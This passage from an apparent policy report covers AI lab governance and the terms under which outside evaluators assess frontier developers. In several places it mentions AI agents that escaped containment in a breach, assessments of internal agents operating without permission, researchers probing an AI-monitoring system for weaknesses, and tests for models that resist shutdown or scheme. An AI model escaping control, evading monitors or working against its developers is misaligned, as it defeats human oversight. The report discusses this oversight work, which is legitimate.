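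In 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India without waiting for that review. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told *The New York Times* in June 2024 that the safety board learned of the tests from reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing the technology more widely. Microsoft at first denied having used any OpenAI model in India. After looking further, it confirmed that Bing had mixed in results from an early GPT-4 in small tests. It acknowledged that the safety board had not reviewed the tests beforehand, but said the board had approved them later.

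*The New Yorker* added in April 2026 that Microsoft had run the test against OpenAI's advice, according to Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. If so, Microsoft was mainly at fault for the test itself. The safety board could withhold approval, but it couldn't stop a company that already had the model from testing it.

Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, confirmed under oath that Microsoft deployed the model before the board had evaluated it. She didn't think the model posed a huge risk, but she said OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful", according to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*. Piedmont Exedra reported that Musk's lawyers had called her as a witness. Under cross-examination, she conceded that OpenAI's approach to safety was probably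 better than that of xAI, Musk's AI company.

OpenAI's directors had a separate complaint, that nobody had told them about the test. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in March 2025 that they learned of it when an employee stopped one of them on the way out of a six-hour board meeting. Neither Altman nor OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had mentioned it during the meeting. According to the newspaper, Altman had also told the directors that the joint board had approved three new GPT-4 features. When one director, Helen Toner, asked for the paperwork, she found approval for only one of them.

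Mira Murati described a similar episode under oath. She testified that when she was OpenAI's chief technology officer, Altman told her the legal department had decided a new model didn't need to go through the Deployment Safety Board (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). Asked whether he had been telling the truth, she answered "no" (Futurism, *Under Oath*). Altman took the stand the following week and rebutted testimony that disparaged his leadership (Fortune, 2026). Murati's testimony is strong evidence of what he told her, but it can't rule out that he had misunderstood the lawyers.

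### The removal and return of Sam Altman

In November 2023 the nonprofit's board used its strongest power by dismissing the chief executive. Its six members at the time were Altman, Brockman, D'Angelo, Toner, the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever.

The board was already divided over *Decoding Intentions*, a paper that Toner, who worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, had published that October with Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels. *Decoding Intentions* asked how governments and companies can make their promises about AI believable, and recommended costly signals, meaning actions that would be damaging to anyone who didn't mean them. Its example was Anthropic, which had given up an early lead by holding back its chatbot Claude until another company released a comparable product. By contrast, the paper said, OpenAI's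 launch of ChatGPT seemed to have encouraged frantic corner-cutting elsewhere.

Altman told colleagues in an email that he had reprimanded Toner, *The New York Times* reported. He thought the paper could damage OpenAI while US regulators were investigating the company, and that any criticism from a director carried a lot of weight. Toner defended the paper as academic work. Sutskever testified in October 2025 that he had found publishing it "a strange thing for her to do" and had at one point supported asking her to leave the board. Toner has said that after the paper came out, Altman lied to other directors to try to get her removed.

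The paper worsened a conflict that had already begun. Sutskever testified that he had considered replacing Altman for at least a year, and had waited until most of the directors were not obviously friendly with Altman. At the independent directors' request, he wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He sent it by disappearing email, and he kept it from Altman because he expected Altman to find a way to end the discussions.

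Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati, including evidence about Altman's alleged statement on the Deployment Safety Board. Sutskever admitted that he hadn't checked this with OpenAI's lawyers and didn't know whether GPT-4 Turbo, the model in question, had gone through the review. The directors therefore acted partly on second-hand evidence. Murati didn't give her own account in court until 2026.

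On 17 November, Sutskever, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. They gave no examples in public. According to California Insider, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, later testified that he couldn't get a clear answer from them either and called the affair "amateur city". He had Microsoft's lawyers prepare a new company to take in OpenAI's departing staff. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to join Microsoft unless the directors resigned.

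Altman returned after five days, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats, while D'Angelo stayed on with two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers.

People involved still disagree about whether the dispute concerned safety. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, so it could hardly tell how well they worked. She also said the board had no warning of ChatGPT's launch (Fortune, 2024). Nadella suggested that jealousy or poor communication might have played a part. OpenAI relies on a review by the law firm WilmerHale, of which it published only a summary. The review blamed a breakdown in trust and found that the board's decision didn't arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development.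 It also found that the directors had acted within their authority, but that Altman's conduct didn't require his removal and that they hadn't made a full inquiry or let him respond.

The two sides may disagree less than they seem to. If a director can't trust what the chief executive tells her about safety reviews, that is a safety problem as well as a trust problem, even if no particular product is dangerous. Sutskever, who voted for the dismissal, agreed with part of the criticism, testifying that the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced.

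OpenAI's lawyers also questioned the directors' loyalties. Sutskever testified that, within days of the dismissal, the board discussed a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. He said he opposed it and remembered Toner as the most supportive director, but didn't know which company had proposed it. The lawyers pointed out that Toner had been associated with Open Philanthropy, a funder connected with Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. This doesn't show that Toner acted for Anthropic, but it does show that directors without shares in a company can still have connections that others will question.

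### Anthropic's trust and its Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic tried to separate control from ownership before it had a crisis. In September 2023 it announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five members had no financial stake in the company. Anthropic chose the first trustees, and they choose their own successors after consulting the company. The trust holds a special class of shares that lets it appoint and remove some directors, and Anthropic promised that it would be able to choose a majority of the board within four years. The trust's first appointee, the software executive Jay Kreps, joined the board in May 2024, and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, followed a year later.

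The trustees can't veto a model themselves. They would have to persuade the directors or replace enough of them, which could take much longer than a launch. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic defends this as a sensible precaution because the structure is experimental, and it would be useful if the trustees behaved badly. But if the trustees got a very profitable model blocked, shareholders might soon take away the trust's powers.

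The Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive who oversees Anthropic's safety policy, has day-to-day authority. Under the version of the policy adopted in October 2024, this officer and the chief executive review the test results and safeguards and decide together whether to go ahead. They must share their decision and the evidence behind it with the board and the trust before proceeding, so the trustees see the evidence after management has decided.

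Jared Kaplan, the chief scientist and a co-founder with a large stake in the company, took over the post that month. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, which weakens the personal financial motive, though a founder may also want the company to succeed for other reasons.

Neither the trust nor the officer is publicly known to have stopped a release. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards as a precaution, before establishing that the model needed them.

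### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind has two main review councils, both led by its own executives. Shane Legg, a co-founder, leads the AGI Safety Council, which studies the risks of very capable systems and recommends precautions. The Responsibility and Safety Council reviews research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI principles. Its co-chairs are Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, who runs the responsibility team.

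Google DeepMind's safety framework, as revised in February 2025, allows the general release of a model that reaches a capability threshold only after an "appropriate" governance body accepts the argument that the model is safe. Google doesn't specify which body that is. Neither council is publicly known to have blocked a model. DeepMind's founders spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, until Google ended the talks in 2021, according to *The Wall Street Journal*.

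At Meta, senior managers decide whether a frontier model is safe to release. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes, so the board can't easily overrule him. Management does sometimes hold a product back, as it did recently when it delayed the Muse model.

Meta also reviews ordinary changes to Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp for risks to privacy and to users. Risk specialists at the company used to discuss each change and had to approve it before launch. NPR reported in May 2025 that Meta planned to automate up to 90 per cent of these assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an immediate decision from an AI system, with a list of requirements. The team would then confirm for itself that it had met them.

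Meta said that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still examine new and complicated issues, but NPR saw internal documents in which the company considered automating reviews in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. Automation could make reviews more consistent and give specialists more time for hard cases. But a reviewer who thinks a questionnaire leaves out something important can delay a launch to ask more questions, while an automated system may never detect the omission.

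### Why a board may not use its power

Directors learn most of what they know from the people they supervise. Kolter testified that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI (Lopatto and Field, 2026). They all work for the company, and the committee that checks their conclusions is made up of part-time directors. The committee can ask for more data, and Kolter says it often has, but it has to know what to ask about. The directors who learned of the India test from an employee leaving a meeting could easily have missed it.

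Honest briefings can also leave directors unsure. Lopatto (2026) reported that Toner, in her deposition, compared making AI models to alchemy and said the safety board's methods had become "somewhat less slapdash" over time. A director who wants to stop a launch based on such tests must weigh a vague danger against a definite loss of revenue. The rule that OpenAI's directors must ignore shareholders' interests helps because it gives them a legal reason to discount the loss.

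Employees can make a board's decision impossible to carry out by threatening to quit. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, the company was arranging for staff to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and the dismissal put that sale at risk. Many of the employees who signed the letter threatening to quit probably also admired Altman or thought the board had behaved badly, so nobody can say how much the money mattered. Sutskever testified that he wasn't worried about losing his own shares.

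Investors can put pressure on a board without holding votes. Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board in 2023, but it supplied the company's computing power and could offer jobs to its whole staff. The directors still had all their legal powers when they agreed to reinstate Sam Altman as chief executive, less than a week after firing him.

Smaller powers seem easier to use. Kolter's committee asked for delays without meeting resistance, perhaps because nobody loses their job over a delay and investors may hardly notice it. The committee could also be effective without refusing anything, if managers fixed problems because they expected it to object. A low number of refusals is therefore weak evidence that a committee is failing. The number of times management changed its plans after a committee asked a question would be better evidence, but companies rarely publish that.

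### Whether OpenAI's nonprofit must answer for the July 2026 breach

Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI's nonprofit is ultimately accountable for the Hugging Face breach. Safety and security is the one area where the nonprofit kept full control after the restructuring, and the group considers the employees' choices about testing and supervising the prototype to be safety and security decisions. The group wants OpenAI to disclose when the Safety and Security Committee learned of the earlier escapes and what it did about them.

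OpenAI says the committee is overseeing its investigation of the breach. As of September, OpenAI had not said whether the committee knew of the warnings beforehand. Taylor, who chairs both boards, had testified that spring that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". That is an odd description of a body that can halt any release, but he was answering a question about whether the nonprofit employed safety researchers, so he may not have meant to deny that it oversees the company.

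The terms OpenAI agreed to with California support much of the group's argument. They give the committee oversight of safety practices in "model development and deployment", and testing a prototype is part of development. If the committee never asked how OpenAI isolated its most dangerous tests, it neglected part of its job.

It is harder to show that anyone broke the rule against considering shareholders' interests. The rule binds directors and committee members, but on-call employees let the test continue. The committee's approval right also extends only as far as its practice before the restructuring, which may have covered little besides launches. The unpublished contract between the nonprofit and the company might settle that point. California's attorney general is entitled to a copy and can take a dispute over the memorandum to the San Francisco Superior Court.

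## Outside evaluators: who chooses them, what they see and what they may publish

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee gets most of its information from the company's own staff. An outside evaluator, a separate organisation that tests a developer's models or checks its safety practices, can give a second account. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI also began to admit embedded evaluators, whose staff work inside the company with access to internal systems.

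So far, developers have chosen their outside evaluators and negotiated with each one separately. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes evaluators facing an imbalance of power and possible conflicts of interest because no common rules govern the work. Whether an evaluator can be trusted therefore depends heavily on its contract.

### Five terms that decide an evaluator's independence

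A company that picks its own evaluator can pass over its harshest critics. It may also be able to reject individual members of the evaluator's team. In the Gujarat audit trial, researchers assigned auditors by lottery instead of letting factories choose them.

Payment includes anything of value that the company gives the evaluator, such as free use of its models. An evaluator that depends on these benefits has a reason not to upset the company.

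Access means the models, code, training data and records that an evaluator can examine, and the time it has to do so. An evaluator who sees only the finished model can easily misread a good result. John Steidley of Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gives the example of a test of whether a model resists being shut down. An evaluator needs the training data to find out whether the developer trained the model to do well on that test, as TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* reports.

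Talking with staff helps evaluators learn what to ask. An outsider who saw only the test scores would probably not have learned of the message board that OpenAI's staff noticed before the Hugging Face breach, but an employee who knew about it could have told them. TecnoAndroid reports that many researchers, including some at Apollo Research, think permanent outside observers could have prevented the breach. That is plausible, but only if OpenAI had let them watch that test.

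A developer's control over publication ranges from the right to comment on a draft, to the right to redact parts of it, to the right to block the whole report. Evaluators also need to know whether they may tell readers that something is missing.

An evaluator with more access to a company's systems could reveal more of its secrets. This gives the company a stronger reason to want control over the report, which can make publication harder to negotiate.

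### METR's pilot with four companies

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and reviews companies' risk assessments, ran the year's broadest outside evaluation. From 16 February to 16 March 2026, it assessed the risk that AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start operating without anyone's knowledge or permission. Each company provided its most capable internal models, the models' unedited written reasoning, and confidential information about how it used and monitored them.

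For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR first wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its confidential information METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, which the companies had no right to approve. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made small corrections and additions in response to their comments. This was an improvement on some of METR's earlier agreements, which had required it to submit reports for approval.

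But any company could leave the pilot silently, for any reason, until it approved the release of its information. Readers know that four companies stayed until the end, but they can't tell whether another started and then withdrew. In Oostrom's study of psychiatric trials, missing results of this kind made drugs look better than they were. The companies could also remove or anonymise anything confidential about themselves, and METR disclosed these changes only when it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions. It acknowledges that some interesting supporting details were left out without a note.

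METR is unusually frank about why it accepted these terms. It says its dependence on good relationships with the companies influenced both the option to leave silently and its reluctance to contest redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it couldn't firmly defend and that had little bearing on its main question, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR stands by its conclusions, and leaving out a weak claim is often good practice. Still, the companies had the most to lose from a comparison, and the public would have learned something from it.

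### Two investigations at OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI systems, planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face breach, but the work took six days over three visits. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that the researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps.

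In six days, three researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood, could read only a small part of the transcripts OpenAI had given them. They therefore gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered much worse than a human researcher's. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' analyses were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones.

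OpenAI removed confidential information from the published report. The researchers also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after OpenAI commented, though they say nothing else important to their conclusions was removed. They praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them. They also admitted that their worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents affected how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

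A company can have legitimate reasons to ask an outside evaluator to change a report's emphasis, since it may know that a finding sounds worse than it is. But the evaluator then has to judge whether the company is correcting a mistake or protecting its reputation, which is harder to do fairly when the evaluator also hopes to be invited to assess other companies' products.

In a separate exercise from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to OpenAI to look for ways around the company's system for monitoring its agents. The two could read internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI had someone accompany them on site, and they worked on its devices, which never left the building. They found several weaknesses. OpenAI says it has fixed them, but the researchers haven't verified this.

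After external evaluators carried out a pilot review of its AI monitoring system, OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public got only a broad summary, on 22 October, ten weeks after the review ended. OpenAI could redact sensitive material from the summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose that it had done so, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Earlier that month, OpenAI had told Reuters that its standard practice includes letting evaluators disclose whether it has made major redactions, so this review seems to have been an exception.

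OpenAI had a good reason to publish only a summary, since a detailed public guide to evading its monitoring would have been dangerous. It is harder to see why the researchers couldn't say whether OpenAI had removed anything from the summary, because knowing that a passage is missing gives an attacker very little help.

### Anthropic's agreement with METR

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later. Yet on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication, two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve the full text of reports.

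The companies worried that an evaluator's staff might take company secrets to a rival. The negotiators discussed having company employees watch embedded evaluators at work, and forbidding an evaluator's staff from working inside two developers at once. These worries have some basis. According to METR's *Updates*, attackers stole one of its access keys for public models earlier in 2026 and later probed its systems, although METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

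Anthropic's agreement with the outside evaluator METR, announced on 15 October, is the most generous of the year. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR may object to them publicly without revealing what was removed.

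UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic is also encouraging its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on similar risks. This may be as useful as the access to computer systems, because METR's researchers won't always know which records to request.

Excluding model design from what METR sees could matter for safety as well as for trade secrets. For example, a model's design affects how much of its reasoning people can read, and monitoring often depends on reading it. METR can publicly dispute a redaction, but that won't help it assess design information it was never shown.

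Anthropic compares METR's work inside the company to banking, in which regulators station permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. The daily work is similar, but bank inspectors have legal powers and banks can't choose them, whereas Anthropic invited METR.

Anthropic is building a three-tier system for outside evaluators, and METR is the only one in the highest tier. Evaluators in the middle tier will get less access but can publish without permission. Those in the lowest tier will carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in the lowest tier while it reviews the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more freedom afterwards.

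A trial period for a new partner is reasonable, and careless publication about biology could help an attacker. But biological weapons are also among the worst dangers that Anthropic tests for, and SecureBio would need the company's permission to publish a conclusion that Anthropic had underestimated them.

### Altman's pledge and OpenAI's November agreements

On 12 September, shortly after Amodei announced his plan, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators "employee-like access" to its internal systems. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which it presented as support for its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's earlier, much stronger promise.

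Apollo's terms are the best documented. Six Apollo researchers will work inside OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models could secretly work against the company's intentions. They will receive relevant code, training data and test results, but only for the models, periods and claims that the two sides have agreed on. OpenAI may withhold information because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, but it has promised not to withhold data merely because it might make the company look bad, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

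OpenAI chooses which of its employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if any other employee approaches Apollo's team, Apollo must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee with information that could embarrass OpenAI could reasonably find this requirement discouraging.

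Apollo will publish two reports. According to its statement, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Some other accounts are less precise and mention only that OpenAI can remove confidential information or limit the evidence.

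This protects Apollo from the crudest censorship, but it doesn't settle what happens when a fact is both confidential and embarrassing, as many facts about a failed safety test would be. Readers could get Apollo's conclusion with only a note that the evidence is confidential.

A further condition is that Apollo may publish what it learns in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, if an engineer said that colleagues had ignored an alarm and OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but asking for confirmation would also reveal to the company that somebody had talked.

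The other three agreements are narrower or vaguer. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date and can set its own priorities within that run. In October METR had published a proposal for such assessments, in which it said evaluators should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that its agreement is "less expansive" than the proposal, according to Mother Jones. METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed on another test of the company's monitoring.

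Transluce, a research lab, will look for gaps in the tests that OpenAI uses to check whether its trained models behave as intended. OpenAI must approve in advance which models and documents Transluce sees and which researchers it meets. Goodfire, which sells software for examining the inner workings of AI models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that the "primary audience" for this work is OpenAI's own researchers. Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns.

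Critics quickly compared these terms with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where much of the company's everyday discussion takes place. Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators until the company dismissed him in October. He called Altman's pledge "just an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back", according to Boise State Public Radio.

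OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to more employees and have a way to obtain official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was sharing some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models.

This is a good defence of starting with a pilot, but it doesn't answer the complaint about the pledge. Anthropic had no agreed standards to follow either, yet a month earlier it had given METR nearly the same access as its own risk assessors. Altman promised something similar, and OpenAI hasn't yet delivered it. To its credit, OpenAI let Apollo describe the limits of its access in public, which is one reason critics could make the comparison. OpenAI has also admitted four organisations at once, while Anthropic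 has given such deep access to only one.

The table sets out the main terms of each arrangement. METR's *Featured Research* states that the organisation accepts no payment for assessing risks.

| Arrangement (2026) | Selection | Payment | Access | Contact with staff | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot, February to March | Four companies volunteered | None to METR | Best internal models and confidential information | Staff answered METR's requests | No company approval, but redactions and silent exit possible |
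| Hugging Face inquiry | OpenAI invited METR and Redwood | None to METR | Six days on site, with transcripts of the agents' activity | Technical contact at OpenAI | OpenAI redacted the report and commented on it |
| Monitoring exercise at OpenAI, July to August | One researcher each from METR and Redwood | None to METR | Internal code and documents, on OpenAI's devices | Some technical staff | Broad summary, with redactions the researchers couldn't disclose |
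| Anthropic and METR, October | Anthropic chose METR | None to METR | Close to that of Anthropic's risk assessors | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | No veto; METR may dispute narrow redactions in public |
| OpenAI and Apollo, November | OpenAI chose Apollo | OpenAI usually offers it | Agreed models, periods and claims | Staff selected by OpenAI | Two reports; no redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable |
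| OpenAI and METR, November | OpenAI chose METR | None to METR | One large training run | Within agreed limits | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| OpenAI and Transluce, November | OpenAI chose Transluce | OpenAI usually offers it | Approved models and documents | Approved researchers | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| OpenAI and Goodfire, November | OpenAI chose Goodfire | OpenAI usually offers it | Training runs and the inner workings of models | Works for OpenAI's researchers | Selected findings as the work progresses |

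Mother Jones reports that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the assessor's team. The magazine disclosed in the article that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.

### What the evaluators stand to gain

METR can afford to refuse fees because donors and other funders promised it about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But METR also says that companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it free access to their models. It uses this access for research and engineering as well as for evaluations, so a company that withdrew it would disrupt much more than a single assessment.

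According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, Anthropic's criteria call for an evaluator to be independent of the company, for example by holding no shares in it and taking no funding from it. Faculty, which Anthropic announced as its first embedded evaluator, belongs to the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture has a large business helping other companies use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Accenture could satisfy a rule against shares and funding and still lose money if an evaluation damaged Claude's reputation.

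Goodfire has conflicting interests. It has a product to sell, and a successful project at OpenAI would be good publicity. Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, joined a $50 million investment in Goodfire in April 2025. *The Information* reported that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined because it thought it could be more valuable on its own. Mowshowitz treats this refusal as evidence of Goodfire's motives, but also thinks the November agreement looks much like ordinary contract work, which seems right. Goodfire may well make OpenAI's models safer, but its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so the public shouldn't treat it as an audit.

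Many evaluators have worked for AI companies. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, used to work at OpenAI, as did Miles Brundage, who was lead author on *Frontier AI Auditing*. Former employees know how a developer works and where to look for problems, and few other people have the necessary skills. But former employees may also have friends at the company or hope to return. Financial auditing has the same problem when auditors leave to work for their clients.

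The wish to be invited back may be the most important of these interests, because even an unpaid evaluator has it. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". METR's accounts of its pilot and the Hugging Face inquiry support her claim, since its researchers say in both that they made some decisions partly to keep companies willing to cooperate.

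Apollo also works with OpenAI repeatedly. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* records that it examined GPT-5.6 Sol for deception and sabotage before the model's July release. The two had earlier done joint research. A long relationship helps Apollo understand OpenAI's models better, but it also means Apollo has more to lose if the relationship ends.

Still, evaluators do publish criticism. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a section of Anthropic's February risk report and said it didn't think the report adequately supported its conclusion. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR the best access that any developer has granted. This shows that an evaluator can criticize a developer publicly and still get access. But one case can't show that criticism is always safe, and Anthropic might have reacted differently if the review had threatened a launch.

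Evaluators may also have reasons to exaggerate risks. A frightening result attracts attention and can help raise money from donors who worry about AI. This pressure works against the wish to please a company, but nobody knows whether the two cancel out.

Many researchers want to fix these problems by setting common terms for evaluations. More than 200, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter in September calling for evaluators to have control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. METR separately proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly and disclose any limits on access. If every developer accepted the same terms, an evaluator would have less reason to fear being replaced by a more accommodating competitor.

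### The British and American government institutes

Government testers don't need fees from the companies. The UK AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of the Department of Commerce. Both can also draw on classified knowledge, which is useful for assessing threats such as nuclear weapons.

Both institutes have relied on the companies' cooperation for access. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes its agreements with them as voluntary. The American centre received an early version of ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a user's behalf, and later tested the released version by attacking it. The British institute worked with OpenAI on safeguards against biological misuse. Public funding doesn't guarantee enough access, as the British institute found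 when it couldn't properly verify OpenAI's final safeguards for GPT-5.5.

The two institutes have different relationships with industry. The Trump administration dropped "Safety" from the American institute's name in June 2025. It made the renamed centre the industry's main contact for testing within the US government and asked it to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. The centre therefore both tests American companies' AI and helps defend their interests abroad. The British institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name the same year, but it has kept a larger research programme on the risk of people losing control of AI.

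Britain also has a commercial interest, because its government wants AI companies to invest in the country. The agreements it signed with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025 covered economic growth as well as security. Neither institute depends on a developer for its budget, which is an advantage over most private evaluators, but each answers to ministers or officials who may want a developer to succeed.

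### Levels of assurance

An announcement that outsiders have assessed a company could refer to a week of testing or to a year of unrestricted access. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels in *Frontier AI Auditing* to make the difference clear. A level describes how confident people can be in an auditor's conclusions rather than how safe the company is, so an audit at a high level could find that a company is dangerous.

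Level 1 resembles the better outside assessments that companies already allow. Auditors examine a particular system for a limited time and must take much of what the company tells them on trust. At Level 2 they see more confidential information and can check more of the company's statements themselves. Levels 3 and 4 are meant to hold up even if the company tries to deceive its auditors. Level 4 would involve continuous checks strong enough to support an international treaty, whose members would otherwise have to trust one another's companies.

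Brundage and colleagues recommend Level 1 as a starting point for frontier AI in general and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They consider the two higher levels impractical for now.

By these definitions, METR's pilot looks closest to Level 1, because the companies supplied much of the information and METR had little time to check it. Anthropic's October agreement might allow a Level 2 audit, since METR can look at internal systems and talk to staff. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI is harder to classify because it gives Apollo deep access to training records but lets OpenAI decide what to withhold and whom the team may meet. Apollo will have to trust OpenAI about anything it isn't shown.

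The scale would make it harder for a company to advertise a light review as a thorough one, but it wouldn't prevent the company from choosing a friendly auditor. Two auditors with the same Level 2 access could still differ in how willing they were to write an unwelcome report, so rules on selection and payment would also be necessary.

### What the accord and proposed laws require

The White House accord of 29 September commits its signatories to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. Reuters notes that the one-page document doesn't say how such reviews should work. A company can therefore choose its auditor and agree on the terms in private. OpenAI says its four November agreements support its commitments under the accord, but they give the assessors very different amounts of freedom.

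The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would go further. Its original version provided for outside experts to judge whether developers' safety frameworks keep catastrophic risks within acceptable limits. A commentary in Fortune (2026) welcomed the bill because it would create a market for independent verification and attract engineers, auditors and eventually insurers to the field. A market could help with the shortage of skilled people. But if developers could choose among competing verifiers, they might prefer the most lenient, because they would gain from lenient assessments as bond issuers gained from generous credit ratings.

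Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting the bill in November. Her new version would add audit and disclosure requirements for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. It would also expand the reporting of safety incidents and override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, hadn't agreed to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

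State legislators have taken up auditing too, with SB 315 in Illinois and two bills in California. An early version of California's SB 813, from 2025, would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI systems. It would also have required the attorney general to write conflict-of-interest rules for those bodies, including a duty to report their directors and donors. California's other bill, AB 1405, proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report misconduct by them.

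American accounting law shows what more detailed rules could look like. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the collapse of Enron, an energy company whose auditor had also earned large consulting fees from it. The act bars accounting firms from selling many other services to the listed companies they audit, and requires the partner in charge of an audit to step aside after five years. A committee of independent directors, not the managers, must hire the auditor. If a similar law covered AI, OpenAI's managers couldn't choose its assessors, and a company that helped OpenAI debug its training runs couldn't also serve as its independent assessor.

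## Company rules on what researchers may publish and say

Outside evaluators depend partly on a developer's employees to tell them where to look. The developer controls much of what those employees may say through their contracts, its approval of their papers, and its rules about whom they may talk to. Most of these controls have a legitimate purpose, such as preventing staff from publishing a new model's code or describing an unfixed security flaw. But the company also decides what counts as sensitive, and it can be tempted to include anything that would embarrass it.

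### Review before publication

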